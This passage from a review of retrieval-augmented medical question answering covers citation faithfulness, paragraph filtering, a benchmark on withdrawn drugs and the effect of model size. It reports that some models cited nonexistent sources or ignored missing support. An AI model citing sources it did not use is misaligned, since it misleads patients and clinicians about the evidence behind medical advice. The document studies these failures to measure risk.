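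Even when required to cite sources, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 often gave medically correct answers from memory while citing sources that did not exist or ignoring the lack of support. Command R instead reached a wrong conclusion by faithfully following incomplete passages. A simple program can detect a citation to a passage that isn't in the prompt, but finding a real passage that doesn't support the claim requires comparing the two texts.

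Giving a model one small decision at a time may work better than giving it a long procedure. Ghinea and Rîncu (2025), in *UNIBUC-SD at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, used Gemma 3 27B and Mistral Small 24B to answer questions from patients' records. Models often returned the wrong paragraph numbers when asked to choose all the relevant paragraphs at once, but gave more consistent results when asked whether a single paragraph was relevant. Step-by-step reasoning on this narrower decision raised Mistral's score from 41.1 to 52.2, although some smaller models wrote the reasoning and never gave an answer.

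The best filter took a majority vote among three combinations of model and prompt. It kept 91 of 138 relevant paragraphs and 65 of 239 irrelevant ones. Filtering raised the average score of the final answers from 45.6 to 48.1, but it also discarded a third of the relevant paragraphs, which could matter greatly to an individual patient.

### Drugs that are no longer safe to recommend

Retrieval has an obvious advantage when a fact has changed since training. Osama, Amjad and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Trust but Verify* with 103 multiple-choice questions. The expected answer to each was a drug that had since been withdrawn, banned or given a boxed warning, the strongest warning on a US drug label. One of these drugs was rofecoxib, a painkiller that its maker withdrew in 2004 because of heart risks.

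Five open models first had to pick the correct option and explain it. The same models then ran in a system with live web searches. The model proposed a drug, extracted its name and the patient's condition, and reviewed search results from regulators and other medical sources. If it judged the drug unsafe, it tried again, up to three times, and refused if it found no safe option.

| Model | Chose the expected drug | Unsafe recommendations |
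|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3 7B | 84% → 26% | 99% → 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 92% → 31% | 98% → 39% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 80% → 28% | 90% → 36% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97% → 34% | 99% → 38% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77% → 31% | 94% → 41% |

Osama and colleagues report that unsafe recommendations fell by about 53%. That figure matches the smallest drop in percentage points, which was for gpt-oss-120b. The average drop was 58 points, or about 61% of the original rate. The unsafe rate is higher than the rate of choosing the expected drug, so it apparently includes some other options.

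Even with the searches and checks, each model made an unsafe recommendation on 37 to 42 of the 103 questions. This may be partly because 14% to 26% of the calls to the system's components produced no usable result.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from retrieval, because it didn't test search results without the checking step. The original prompt also required the model to choose an option, while the new system could refuse. Being allowed to refuse could have reduced unsafe answers even without a search.

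The test also had no questions whose correct answer was a safe drug, so it can't measure how often the checking step would block a suitable one. Some of the drugs counted as unsafe may be appropriate for certain patients, because doctors can prescribe a drug with a boxed warning.

Osama and colleagues also tried a few questions on proprietary models with web search on. GPT-5.3 acknowledged that rofecoxib had left the market but still chose it. These are isolated examples, but they show that a model can find the right information and still fail to apply it to its answer.

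### How much model size still matters

In the banned-drug results, the 7B model did slightly better than the 120B one, but the remaining task is simple once the search has found that a drug is banned. Larger models have a clearer advantage when they must interpret the text, so these results are weak evidence that retrieval makes model size unimportant.

*Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* (Wind, Sopa and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 104 radiology questions under three conditions: without retrieval, with a single search, and with a report based on separate searches for each possible answer. A radiologist judged the text retrieved for the reports relevant to 48 of the questions. The last column shows how many of those 48 each model still got wrong.

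| Model | No retrieval | Single search | Report | Wrong with relevant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 37% | 46% | 42% | 27 (56%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 46% | 53% | 62% | 21 (44%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55% | 59% | 71% | 12 (25%) |
| Qwen3 8B | 66% | 73% | 76% | 6 (13%) |
| MedGemma 27B | 71% | 75% | 81% | 3 (6%) |
| GPT-5 | 82% | 80% | 88% | 3 (6%) |

Wind and colleagues divide these errors by all 104 questions, which gives 26% for the smallest model and 3% for GPT-5. Dividing by 48 better measures the risk of a wrong answer when the search succeeds.

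The reports reduced the gap between Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-5 from 27 points to 17. With a report, MedGemma 27B did about as well as GPT-5 without one, but GPT-5 also improved with a report. When given relevant text, Qwen3 8B made half as many errors as Qwen2.5 7B, so size was not the only factor. With 104 questions, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

The small models also relied on larger ones for two steps. Mistral Large, with 123 billion parameters, extracted the key terms from each question, and GPT-4o mini assembled the report. A hospital that ran only an 8-billion-parameter model would have to use it for these steps too, and might get worse results.

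Ghinea and Rîncu's system, which uses smaller models, scored 53.8 for how well its citations matched the evidence, compared with 33.6 for Llama 3.3 70B. This is another apparent win for smaller models, but it shows the value of a good pipeline more than the models' ability. The smaller models had a carefully designed filter and several attempts at each decision, while the larger one used a single prompt, with retries only for invalid replies. In development tests, marking every paragraph as relevant scored 48.8, above the larger model's 43.1.

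Joren and colleagues' 115 human-labelled examples separate the two effects of size more clearly. When the retrieved passages contained enough information to answer the question, Gemma 2 27B answered 25% of questions wrongly, compared with 3% to 18% for four proprietary models. When they didn't, it answered 35% wrongly, within the proprietary models' range of 15% to 40%. The stronger models were better at using the right text, but not consistently better at declining when it was missing. A hospital might therefore reduce errors by moving to a larger model, but it would still need to test its system on questions its documents can't answer.
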